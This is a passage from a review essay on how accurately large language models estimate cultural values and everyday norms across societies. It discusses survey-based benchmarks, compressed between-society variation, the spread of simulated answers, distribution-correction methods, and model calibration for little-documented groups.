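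Memorisation may also partly explain the good placements. Wightman and colleagues think it highly likely that current models have memorised World Values Survey questions and results, so they chose a different survey. Models may have memorised the Inglehart–Welzel map too, since it has appeared in a great many publications. The map also averages several questions into each dimension, so errors on single questions can cancel out.

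A harder test is whether a model adds anything to existing survey data. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement of World Values Survey respondents, and had the models predict each person's answers to 16 questions. They compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, using half of the survey, which they had set aside. The table was right 38.8% of the time. The models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they gave a single answer, and at best 28% when they gave a distribution. But on American attitudes, the best models tied with the table.

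Exact matches make the gap look larger than it is, because many World Values Survey scales run from 1 to 10 and a near miss counts as wrong. Measured in scale points, the best model's average error was 1.83, compared with 1.74 for the table. The models also reproduced the overall distribution of answers fairly well, but that distribution pools 63 countries, so matching it requires no knowledge of any one of them. And a lookup table needs a survey. It shows that models are a poor replacement for data that exist, and says nothing about groups for which there are none. (The test used demographic descriptions only, not descriptions of a person's values.)

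Chen and colleagues also found that the models overestimated how well demographic characteristics predict people's answers. For most combinations of question and characteristic, differences between groups made up a larger share of the variation among simulated people than among real ones. This can be consistent with findings that models make societies too similar, because the share also depends on the variation within groups. Suppose that, in the partial pooling example, a model halves the real differences between countries (t falls from 1 to 0.5) but gives nearly everyone in a country the same answer (s falls from 2.5 to 0.5). The share then rises from 0.14 to 0.50, so nationality looks far more predictive even though the countries differ less. Sampling may also account for some of the excess. There were only about 91 simulated respondents per question, and with one or two people per country,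 chance alone makes country look predictive.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the most informative study for little-documented groups. Its comparison data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, including 16 in Africa and 22 in Asia, in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations, and are much less well known than the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map.

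The researchers asked GPT-5 for the average rating that people in each society would give each scenario. They repeated each request five times and averaged the replies. From the results they formed two hypotheses, which they preregistered and tested on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hypotheses were that models understate differences between societies, and that they identify those differences better for behaviour that people consider vulgar. Both held for all three models.

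The researchers divided the standard deviation of each model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. The ratio was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for the other two models, so the differences between societies were more than twice as large in the survey as in the models' estimates. Within a society, however, the models' ratings varied 33% to 58% more from scenario to scenario than the survey's did, which shows that the models had no general tendency to give middling numbers. For example, a model might exaggerate how much more acceptable it is to laugh at a party than at a funeral, but understate how much that depends on the country.

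The second measure was whether the models correctly identified which societies were more accepting and which were more disapproving. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the models' estimates with the survey averages across societies. These correlations averaged 0.23 for Claude, 0.24 for GPT-5.4, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for Gemini. Within a single society, by contrast, estimates and survey averages correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. A benchmark that reported only the within-society correlation would make the models' cultural knowledge look excellent, although most of that correlation reflects which behaviour is acceptable nearly everywhere.

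Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to. The more often people answered that it was vulgar, the better the models did, even after allowing for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviours, though they treat this as provisional because they studied only 15. If they are right, a society may have plenty written about its rules on kissing but nothing about when one may read a newspaper, so the scarcity of text depends partly on the topic.

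Asking in the survey's own language helped a little, raising the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 across 16 societies. But none of the four models recovered the real differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which used the same Arabic questionnaire, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, which ranked second for the fourth model. The ratings were not especially close to those of actual Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness.

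The survey did not use representative samples. In an average society, 70% of respondents were students, and a typical average is based on 54 ratings. To check the effect of having so many students, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its answers with students' ratings. The correlation was 0.30, hardly higher than the 0.28 for the general question. The samples' answers about belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice followed those of representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 across countries.

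### Compressed, but still too varied

Good estimates based on weak information should vary less than the true values, as in partial pooling, so half-size differences are not necessarily a flaw to be corrected by enlarging them. The following calculation, which is not in the study, uses the study's published figures to estimate how much smaller the variation should be.

Take one scenario and measure how far each society lies from the average of all societies. Let the real deviations have standard deviation σ, let the model's have standard deviation kσ, and let r be the correlation between the two. If the model has the overall average right, its mean squared error is

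σ² × (1 − 2rk + k²)

If a model's estimates have a correlation of r with societies' real ratings and k times their spread, the mean squared error is smallest when k = r. The best linear predictor therefore shows r times the real spread. If k reaches 2r, the error rises to σ², the variance of the real ratings, which is the same error as giving every society the average rating. Partial pooling follows the same rule. With weight w on a group's own answers, its estimates have √w times the real spread and a correlation of √w with the truth.

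GPT-5's estimates correlate with the survey results at about r = 0.27, and their standard deviation is about 0.49 times the survey's (k). The estimates therefore vary less than the survey results, but nearly twice as much as their accuracy justifies.

Sampling noise affects the ratio by making the survey averages look more varied than the societies really are, and it also weakens the correlation. Eriksson and colleagues publish corrected versions of both figures, but only their corrected correlation also removes the random variation between a model's repeated replies. The table applies each correction to both figures by dividing the measured correlations by 0.90, the highest value the survey's noise allows on average, and multiplying the corrected ratios by the square root of each model's reliability.

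| Model | Measured: k | Measured: r | Survey noise removed: k | Survey noise removed: r | Model noise also removed: k | Model noise also removed: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

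The middle pair of columns describes the estimates a user would get by averaging five replies. All four models' estimates vary too much between societies. GPT-5's squared error is about 3% lower than if every society were given the same rating, although the information in its estimates would allow a 9% reduction. Claude does no better than this uniform rating. Gemini comes closest to its potential, with a reduction of 11% out of a possible 13%. In the last pair of columns, most of the excess variation disappears for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so most of it was random variation between replies, which averaging more replies would reduce. Much of it remains for GPT-5 and Claude.

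The calculation assumes that squared error is the right measure, that average figures can stand for 150 scenarios with different values of k and r, and that the models get the overall level of the ratings right. The last assumption is false, because the models rated behaviour on average 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than respondents did. Correcting the level would not change the rule for k, but correcting for biased samples might. If students in some countries are unusual, the true correlations could be higher, which would justify more spread.

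A correlation of 0.3 means that the models' estimates of how a society differs from others are roughly as informative as interviewing one or two of its members. Each survey average typically rests on 54 ratings, and about a fifth of the variance in these averages is noise. This implies that a single randomly chosen respondent's rating would correlate with the society's true average at about 0.27, and the average of two respondents' ratings at about 0.37. An accurate error bar for GPT-5 would be only about 5% narrower than one for a society about which it had no information.

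Asking Claude in the survey's language raised k from 0.41 to 0.82 in those 16 societies, but r only from 0.24 to 0.29. This nearly eliminated the compression, but k rose well above 2r, so by the same rule, giving every society the same rating would have been more accurate.

The overall ratio k doesn't show whether a model keeps its estimates close to the average only where data is scarce. A model could have the right k overall and still keep close to the average for well-documented groups while varying its estimates more for little-documented ones.

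### Is scarce data the cause?

Error tended to be lower for more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's overall difference in level and correlated the remaining error with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Over 85 societies, the correlations ranged from −0.52 for GPT-5.4 to −0.77 for Gemini. Poorer countries tend to have less text online, so the models may have done worse where they had less text to train on, but these correlations alone don't show that.

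How unusual a society's norms are, measured as the distance between its ratings and the average of other societies, also predicted error. So did how much its average ratings differ between scenarios. In a regression that included both, development added little to the prediction. Its standardised coefficient ranged from −0.17 to +0.15 and was clearly different from zero only for GPT-5 and Gemini.

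A model with no information about any particular society might give all 90 the same ratings. Its error for each society would be the distance between that society's norms and those ratings, so it would do well on typical societies and badly on unusual ones. If typical societies happen to be richer, error would fall with development even though the model had equally little information about every society. The models' ratings also varied too much from scenario to scenario, which made their errors larger in societies where people rate most behaviour alike, and these tend to be less developed. The raw relationship between development and error therefore does not prove that scarce data causes error.

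The disappearance of the association after adjustment doesn't rule out scarce data as a cause either. With enough good text about a society, a model could estimate even unusual norms accurately. Part of what the adjustment removes may therefore be the effect of scarce data, which would show up as large errors for societies that differ from the average. Development and variation between scenarios also correlate at 0.71, too closely for a regression on 85 societies to separate their effects well.

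A better measure of accuracy is how much of a society's deviation from the average the models recover. Eriksson and colleagues regressed the models' deviations on the real ones, so a slope of 1 would mean full recovery. The four models' average slopes ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 in Western societies, 0.18 to 0.33 in Africa, and 0.26 to 0.44 in Asia. If a lack of text were the main obstacle, the slopes should have been clearly higher in the West, but they weren't. The comparison is rough because survey noise lowers the slope most where real deviations are small, as they may be in the West. Still, it suggests that frontier models lack precise information about everyday norms in rich countries too.

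Neither this study nor the one by Kazemi and colleagues settles whether models estimate a society's values better when more has been written about it. The earlier study measured the amount of text but used a crude definition of error. The later one measured error carefully but used development as a stand-in for the amount of text. To answer the question, researchers would have to count what people have written about each society's norms, preferably separating insiders' writing from outsiders', and check whether models recover more of a society's differences when there is more such writing.

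### Groups that no survey reaches

All these results concern groups that somebody has surveyed. The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey left out about two thirds of the world's countries, and its national samples include few people from small minorities.

Some surveyed countries lack answers to the most revealing questions. Daryani and colleagues found that missing items in the World Values Survey were concentrated among politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Nine of their 40 countries lacked at least one component of the cultural map. The Chinese questionnaire omitted 18 of the questions that Kazemi and colleagues wanted to use, including some on elections and civil war. The Global Study of Everyday Norms did not ask people in Saudi Arabia or Kuwait about kissing, the topic on which models do best, although opinion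 in those two societies might be furthest from the average.

Regional surveys fill some of the gaps. SimBench takes its narrower groups from Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, the European Social Survey, one other international survey and one American dataset. Although these surveys are large, Hu and colleagues defined each group by a single characteristic, because combining several left too few people for a reliable distribution of answers. SimBench can therefore test a model's estimates for Muslims or for women, but not for Muslim women in their twenties, let alone for the women in one district of Mumbai who write to Myna Bolo. The European Social Survey also samples only private households, so it excludes homeless people and those in prisons or care homes.

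Benchmarks can only score estimates for groups that have been surveyed, and these are not typical of groups with scarce data. Survey results are usually published and may end up in models' training data, which would make those groups' values easier to estimate. Even the "low-resource" languages in the 2024 study have large populations of speakers. Hausa has one of the smallest shares of websites in that study, about 0.0001%, but 54 million native speakers. Accuracy is probably lower for much smaller groups, but there are no survey answers to check the estimates against.

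## Does the spread of a model's answers show how unsure it is?

When no survey exists to check an estimate against, any warning that the estimate is poor has to come from the model itself. One possible sign is the spread of the model's answers. If the answers scatter over the whole scale for one community and bunch together for another, the model may know less about the first community, or the people in that community may just disagree more with each other.

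The World Values Survey asks whether divorce is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The answers of its 2,012 respondents in Singapore averaged 4.14, with a standard deviation of 2.86. An even spread over all ten options would have almost the same standard deviation. A model that produces a wide spread for Singapore is therefore right about the spread, even if it was trained on little text about Singapore.

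### Four ways to get a distribution

The method that takes the least computation is to ask for one answer and read the token-probability distribution, the probabilities the model gives to each option as its next word. The meaning of a wide spread depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks how a typical Singaporean would answer, the spread should reflect the model's ignorance of which answer is typical, because a typical Singaporean has only one answer even if the country is split. If it asks about a randomly chosen Singaporean, the spread should reflect both disagreement among Singaporeans and the model's ignorance about them. These two parts add up, as in the variance formula for groups A and B, and nobody can work out the size of each from the total alone.

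Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers without reasoning first, the counts approach the token probabilities, so they add no new information. The counts also don't show whether the model lacks data about a group, because every run starts from the same best guess. For group B, with its four yes and four no answers, a hundred independent runs of an ideal model would give about 40 to 60 yes answers, the same as for group A. The correct range for a hundred real members of group B is about 20 to 80. More runs make the count more stable, which makes the model look more certain, but they add no information about the group.

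In a persona simulation, researchers give the model a description of one person at a time, such as a married Malay clerk of 45, and pool the answers across many personas. Differences between the personas' answers can reflect disagreement in the population, but the model's ignorance tends to shrink those differences. A model with no information about how Malay and Chinese Singaporeans differ on divorce has no basis for answering differently for them, so the simulated country looks more united than the real one.

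The fourth method is to ask the model what percentage of Singaporeans would choose each option. This verbalised distribution is the only one of the four that directly describes disagreement among people, but it doesn't show how unsure the model is about the percentages. Asking several times or in different ways might reveal that doubt through variation in the replies, but replies also vary for other reasons. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) changed the prompts used to get a model's estimates of Turkish opinion. A relevant change moved the estimated average by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, and an irrelevant change moved it by 1.49.

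Even an ideal forecaster's distribution would hardly show how little it knew about a group. In the partial pooling example, a thousand answers from a group barely narrowed the forecast for a single member. Members of some groups disagree more than members of others, which can easily change the spread by more than those thousand answers did, so a user who saw only the spread could not tell which groups the forecaster knew well.

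### Too narrow in one format, too flat in another

Unlike an ideal forecaster, a real model often gives contradictory answers in the two formats. Liu and colleagues had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and recorded both their token probabilities and their verbalised distributions. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of the questions. On divorce, for example, a model might write that 1 is the most common answer in Singapore but pick 5 when it answers as a Singaporean. Neither format was clearly better at finding the most common human answer. With partial credit for near misses, both scored between about 0.75 and 0.81 out of 1.

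The formats differed far more in spread. Liu and colleagues measured it by normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the weight is on one option and 1 when it is spread equally across all options. Human answers averaged 0.77. The models' token probabilities averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, and their verbalised distributions between 0.83 and 0.87. The same model therefore looks far too certain about a country in one format and a little too unsure in the other, although its knowledge of the country is the same in both.

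Liu and colleagues call the verbalised distribution the model's "knowledge" and the token probabilities its "behaviour". "Behaviour" fits well, since a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer acts on its token probabilities. "Knowledge" seems too generous, because a model can write out percentages for a country it has read almost nothing about.

Token probabilities also concentrate on one answer for subgroups within a well-documented country. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) divided the respondents of a 2020 American election survey into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and read the token probabilities of GPT-4 and three Llama models for each subgroup. In 40% of subgroups, over 95% of the real respondents chose the same option on abortion. GPT-4's answers showed that much agreement in 80% of subgroups. On policy towards unauthorised immigrants,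 the figures were 30% for the real respondents and nearly 100% for GPT-4.

The true gap is probably wider, since many of the real subgroups must look unanimous only because they contain so few people. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per subgroup on average, and only 40 were Hindus. However, the smallest Llama model showed no excess unanimity on abortion, though it was also the least accurate.

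In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated each Singaporean respondent with GPT-5.4 ("silicon sampling" means replacing survey respondents with a language model). They gave the model each person's age, religion, ethnicity, education and ten other characteristics, and simulated them 30 times with each of two procedures. The slow procedure asks a few questions at a time and resets the model in between, while the fast one puts all the questions into a single prompt.

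The slow and fast procedures both produced too little spread on all 27 questions about immigration and ethics. On average, the standard deviation was 24% of the human figure with the slow procedure and 23% with the fast one. On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer.

For divorce, the fast procedure's answers had an average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 1.18, compared with 4.14 and 2.86 among the real respondents. Anyone who treated the simulated Singaporeans as a real sample of 2,012 people would report a national average of 6.24 plus or minus 0.05, even though the survey's average is about two points lower.

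Özkan found that responses were similarly concentrated on one option with richer personas, which included real Turkish respondents' answers to questions about values. In four scenarios with a fixed list of possible reactions, the personas chose the most popular reaction 69% of the time on average. When the same model wrote out the whole distribution at once, it gave the most popular reaction only 36%. Neither figure comes from real people, so the experiment shows that the two formats give different results but not how wrong the personas were.

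A past Turkish election allows a better check. Özkan's simulated individuals gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, more than double its real share of 42.6%. The verbalised distribution was much closer, with a total variation distance of only 0.05 from the official result. Özkan attributes this close match to memory, since the result was public before the model's training data ended.

### Why the answers bunch together

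Li and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose 60% of a group hold one view and 40% hold another. A model that always gives the majority view will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that gives the two views in their true proportions will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. More generally, if a share pᵢ of the group holds view i and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is

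Σ pᵢqᵢ

This sum cannot exceed the largest pᵢ, and it reaches that value when the model always gives the most common view. A model rewarded in training for matching people would therefore give only that view, even if its training data represented minorities perfectly.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text by minimising log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true proportions. This stage should therefore favour 60 and 40. The explanation applies better when a model has to give one best answer, as it does for each persona in a simulation.

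Best guesses about individuals should vary less than the individuals do, as with estimates for whole societies. The 24% that Lam and colleagues measured is roughly what we would expect if their 14 characteristics explained 6% of the variance in people's answers (0.24² ≈ 0.06). That is plausible, because demographic details usually add little to predictions of people's values. GPT-5.4 may therefore have made reasonable guesses about many individuals, and the mistake would be to treat a collection of best guesses as a population.

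Instruction tuning also affects spread. The SimBench study by Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this tuning and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94. It disappeared when the normalised entropy of people's answers reached about 0.8, and on the most divided questions tuning made the predictions worse.

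Hu and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training rewards. Training to predict text heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model learns to cover the whole range of views. Preference training rewards a model for finding one good answer, with little penalty for neglecting the others. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning improved the score by 6.46 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points by reducing spread.

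Part of the pattern may come from the method, because the researchers took token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned ones to state their distributions. Base models may also do well on divided questions without being good at predicting opinion in general. The best of them scored only 15.90 overall, not far above a guess that gives every answer equal probability, and such a guess is nearly right whenever people are evenly divided.

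### Correcting the spread

The standard remedy for bunched answers is temperature scaling. It raises each option's probability pₖ to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. On an ordered scale, though, flattening also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, avoid this by a method called mean-preserving exponential tilting:

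qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

Here rₖ is the value of option k on the scale and qₖ is its corrected probability. A computer searches for the β at which the corrected distribution has the same average as the original.

Suppose a version of the divorce question has only five options, and a model gives them probabilities of 1%, 1%, 9%, 64% and 25%. At T = 2, the correction takes the square root of each probability, giving values in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3 : 8 : 5. Dividing by their sum, 18, gives the distribution in the third column. The average falls from 4.11 to 3.83, so the simulated group becomes less tolerant of divorce, although the correction was only meant to add variety. Tilting then multiplies each option's weight by another factor of 1.33 for every step up the scale (β = 0.28) and rescales again.

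| Option | Original | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never justifiable) | 1% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 64% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| 5 (always justifiable) | 25% | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| Average | 4.11 | 3.83 | 4.11 |
| Standard deviation | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.91 |

Abels and colleagues tested the method on ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan and Moldova. They built personas from individual respondents' answers to ten value questions and averaged the token probabilities over many personas. The personas gave more varied answers than a prompt that only named the country, but their answers still varied much less than real people's. The researchers then chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions. Tilting with these temperatures brought the variance of the simulated answers much closer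 to that of the human answers.

The method has two limits where data is scarce. Choosing T requires human answers, so for an unsurveyed group T has to come from other groups. The borrowed T may be a sensible guess about how much the group's members disagree, but it would not depend on how much the model had read about them. Tilting also preserves the average, even when the average is wrong. It would widen the spread of the simulated Singaporeans' answers but leave their average at 6.24.

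Raising the sampling temperature may not widen the spread of a model's answers. Özkan tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 with simulated Turkish respondents, and the standard deviation stayed at about half that of human respondents. Özkan's explanation is that the missing variation lies between people, while temperature only adds randomness to each simulated person's answer. Another reason may be that models often put nearly all the probability on one answer for a given persona. If one of two options has a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.3 lowers it only to 99.5%.

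Asking a model for the whole distribution of answers produces too much spread. In Özkan's comparison with real survey answers, three models' verbalised distributions had 1.26 to 1.37 times the human standard deviation, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 times for their single answers. The verbalised distributions were still closer to the human ones than the single answers were, by 0.07 to 0.10 in total variation distance. Plain sharpening reduced the spread but shifted the average and lost 0.04 of that gain. A mean-preserving tilt reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human one and brought the distribution another 0.02 closer.

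### Does more spread mean more error?

A spread of the wrong size could still be useful if it were wider where the model's estimates are worse. Lam and colleagues do not test this, but their published figures allow a rough check. Across the 19 ethics questions, the standard deviation of the fast simulation correlates at only 0.22 with the size of the error in its average. When the error is divided by the human standard deviation on each question, the correlation is −0.25. With 19 questions, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

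Two questions can have a similar spread of simulated answers but very different errors. The standard deviations for euthanasia and divorce were 1.05 and 1.18, but the average simulated answer was off by 0.05 points for euthanasia and 2.10 for divorce. Every simulated person said that terrorism and benefit fraud were never justifiable, so neither question had any spread. That was nearly right for terrorism, which real Singaporeans rated 1.29 on average, but less accurate for benefit fraud, which they rated 2.51.

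Across the same 19 questions, the simulated standard deviation correlates at 0.85 with the human one. The correlation drops to 0.58 among the ten questions on which people differ most. In this one model and country, the spread was much too small, but it tended to be larger where people disagreed more. It was little or no help in predicting error.

The test is easy in one respect, because the questions range from terrorism to casual sex and a model needs little local knowledge to guess which of these topics divide people. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) set a harder test in *Whose Norms?*. Their framework, PACT, consists of social situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. At an American restaurant, for example, a diner might prefer to round up the bill, although the custom is to tip 15–20%. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United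 Kingdom and the United States about 63 such situations. Participants chose between the norm and the preference twice, once for what they would do and once for what is socially appropriate.

For each scenario, the researchers calculated human agreement, the share of people who chose the more popular option. They calculated the same share for each model's answers under different personas, then correlated the two across scenarios. The highest correlation among the six models was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. The models' answers also varied little across personas, agreeing on average 96.4% of the time about what is appropriate and 90.7% of the time about what they would do.

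Noise in the human data must account for part of the low correlation, because about 33 judgements per scenario and question are too few to measure agreement precisely. Five of the six models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. But even the variability of GPT-5.4-mini, which was the best at picking the option most people chose, was a poor guide to which scenarios divided them.

Some of the variation in models' answers comes from how the question is presented rather than from differences between people. When Borah and colleagues swapped the order of the two options, the share of cases in which one model, OLMo, chose the norm as the appropriate behaviour rose from 65% to 98%. A researcher who varied the order and pooled the answers might mistake that instability for disagreement within the group, or for the model's ignorance about the group.

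Human participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more room for exceptions in norms they know well. If outsiders do see a culture as more uniform than its members do, a model trained mainly on outsiders' writing about a group might underestimate the disagreement within it and therefore appear sure of its answer.

### A divided group or a missing one

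A model's distribution can have about the same spread as a group's answers and still be wrong about which answers the group gives. Liu and colleagues mixed each model's verbalised distribution with its token probabilities, mainly to make the most likely answers agree. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture had an average normalised entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.73, almost the same as the human 0.75, while the verbalised distributions alone had 0.85. But the mixture put more probability on the wrong options, with a total variation distance from the real answers of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the verbalised distributions.

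Simulated answers can match the human percentages on every question and still miss how real people combine their answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of 100 answers from real and simulated Americans. They measured how far the worst-represented real respondents were from the nearest simulated one, and divided this by the corresponding distance to another real respondent. A second sample of real people would score about 1. Even after the simulated answers were adjusted to match the human percentages on each question, the six models scored 1.13 to 1.15 on the World Values Survey. A statistical model fitted to the human answers and the correlations between them scored 1.04. The simulated combinations of answers left some real people without a close counterpart, even in the United States, which is probably the best-documented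 country.

A flat distribution may therefore mean that the model has learned that a group is divided, or that it has learned nothing about the group and spreads its percentages by default, as probably happened with Mongolia. A narrow distribution may describe a group whose members agree, or it may be a stock answer that the model would give for anyone. We can't tell which from the shape of the distribution or from its agreement with a survey.

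To tell them apart, one has to ask about the estimate as well as the group. A model could give an interval for the average Singaporean view of divorce, which should be narrow if the model has good data and wide if it doesn't, however much Singaporeans disagree. One could also show the model a few new answers from each group. The same answers should shift its estimate for group B far more than its estimate for group A. A model that shifts both equally is not accounting for how much data it already had on each group, even if its original percentages were right.

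## Does model confidence fall where data is scarce?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would ask a model for intervals, or for a stated confidence, about many groups' survey answers, and compare how often it was right about well-documented and little-documented groups. Two papers each cover half of that. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) builds intervals around a population's average answer, but it uses simulated answers and doesn't ask the model how sure it is. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asks models for intervals at stated levels from 90% to 99.8% and finds that they contain the true value too rarely, but its questions are about numerical facts and it doesn't compare groups.

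The remaining evidence consists of an audit of one model's confidence about values, a few related experiments, and a larger body of research on factual questions. This evidence suggests that confidence sometimes drops for less familiar groups and languages, but usually by too little, and partly for reasons unrelated to the amount of training data.

### Confidence about Saudi and American values

JEV, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option and a confidence value between 0 and 1, instead of writing text. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) asked JEV the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire for comparing national cultures. They described 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents, matched by age and gender, and also asked the questions with no respondent described. They did this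 in English and Arabic and in eight request formats, which produced 288,000 answers.

In the format that TypeSafe recommends, JEV's confidence depended more on the language of the request than on the group it was about. Confidence was on average 0.090 lower in Arabic than in English (interval 0.048 to 0.132). This drop seems appropriate, since TypeSafe trained JEV mainly on English and acknowledges that it is less accurate in other languages. But confidence was only 0.024 lower for Saudi respondents than for American ones (interval −0.022 to 0.067), so there may be no gap between the two groups.

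When the instructions and question were in different languages, JEV was slightly more confident with English instructions and an Arabic question than with Arabic instructions and an English question. Its confidence therefore tended to depend on the language of the instructions, whereas the size of the Saudi–American difference in its answers depended mainly on the language of the question.

It is also unclear whether the Arabic answers were worse. Asseri and Asseri compared JEV's Saudi–American difference with the one in the country scores published by Geert Hofstede, who developed the questionnaire. JEV's difference was off by 62% of the published value in English and 60% in Arabic, so by this measure JEV was less confident in Arabic but no less accurate. The measure is rough because Hofstede's scores come from different periods and unmatched samples, and nobody has compared JEV's probabilities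 with the answers of real Saudis. The confidence gap is also not robust, since its interval excluded zero in only three of the eight formats, and changing the format moved average confidence by up to 0.09, as much as changing the language did.

A deeper problem is that JEV's confidence value comes from the shape of its answer distribution, so it is another measure of spread and can't distinguish a divided group from an unfamiliar one. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, give an example from the United States, where data is plentiful. They compared a slightly later version of JEV with Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. JEV predicted that 57.0% see men and women as similar in parenting and that 61.3% see them as similar in workplace abilities. The survey figures were 33.5% and 63.3%. The two predictions have nearly the same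 shape, so any confidence value based on shape would be nearly the same for both, although the first was off by 23.5 points and the second by 2.

Wu and Xiao did not test the confidence value itself, but they found an even larger error, 42.7 points, for women who said traditional values described them well. The answers to three repeated requests varied far less than that, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

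A model's response to contradiction is another sign of its confidence. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested models on social situations in named countries, and in one condition supplied a norm that contradicted the documented one. A confident model should keep to the documented behaviour. Models did so somewhat more for countries where their knowledge was better, with correlations across countries of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.56. This may be the most encouraging result so far, because it concerns norms and covers many countries. But the models' default answers already suited English-speaking countries, so a model that fell back on its default would appear to resist the contradiction for those countries without being any more confident about them.

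### Confidence that does not fall

The rest of the evidence is indirect because it comes from questions of fact. These questions have correct answers, which makes calibration easy to measure, but a model could be well calibrated about facts and poorly calibrated about a group's values, or the reverse.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local customs, beliefs, history and language. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources in 11 language groups, from English and Chinese to Thai and Malay. When models reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the most correct answers, and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2's calibration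 as reasonable, which seems generous for a gap that large.

These figures show that confidence stays high where knowledge is poor. Because they pool all the languages, they don't show whether a model was less confident about Malay customs than about English ones. The benchmark also leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish.

The way MSQA's questions were chosen probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. Question writers could test their drafts on commercial models, and reviewers rechecked questions that models answered too easily. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. If a benchmark kept the 10 questions the model missed and only 10 of the others, it would be right 50% of the time but still 90% confident. MSQA's selection was much milder, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between confidence and accuracy.

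*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the group the same and compares models that differ in how much they know about it. Open models answered 938 questions about Korean culture and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one of four strong commercial models had got wrong. Models developed in Korea, probably trained on more Korean text, tended to have lower calibration errors than much larger multilingual models.

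The published figures suggest a simpler explanation than the Korean models being better judges of their own knowledge. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The last column of the table is calculated on that assumption.

| Model | Correct, of questions attempted | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
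|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B (Korean) | 33.6% | 61.5 | 95% |
| Kanana 1.5-8B (Korean) | 28.1% | 64.1 | 92% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 28.3% | 70.0 | 98% |
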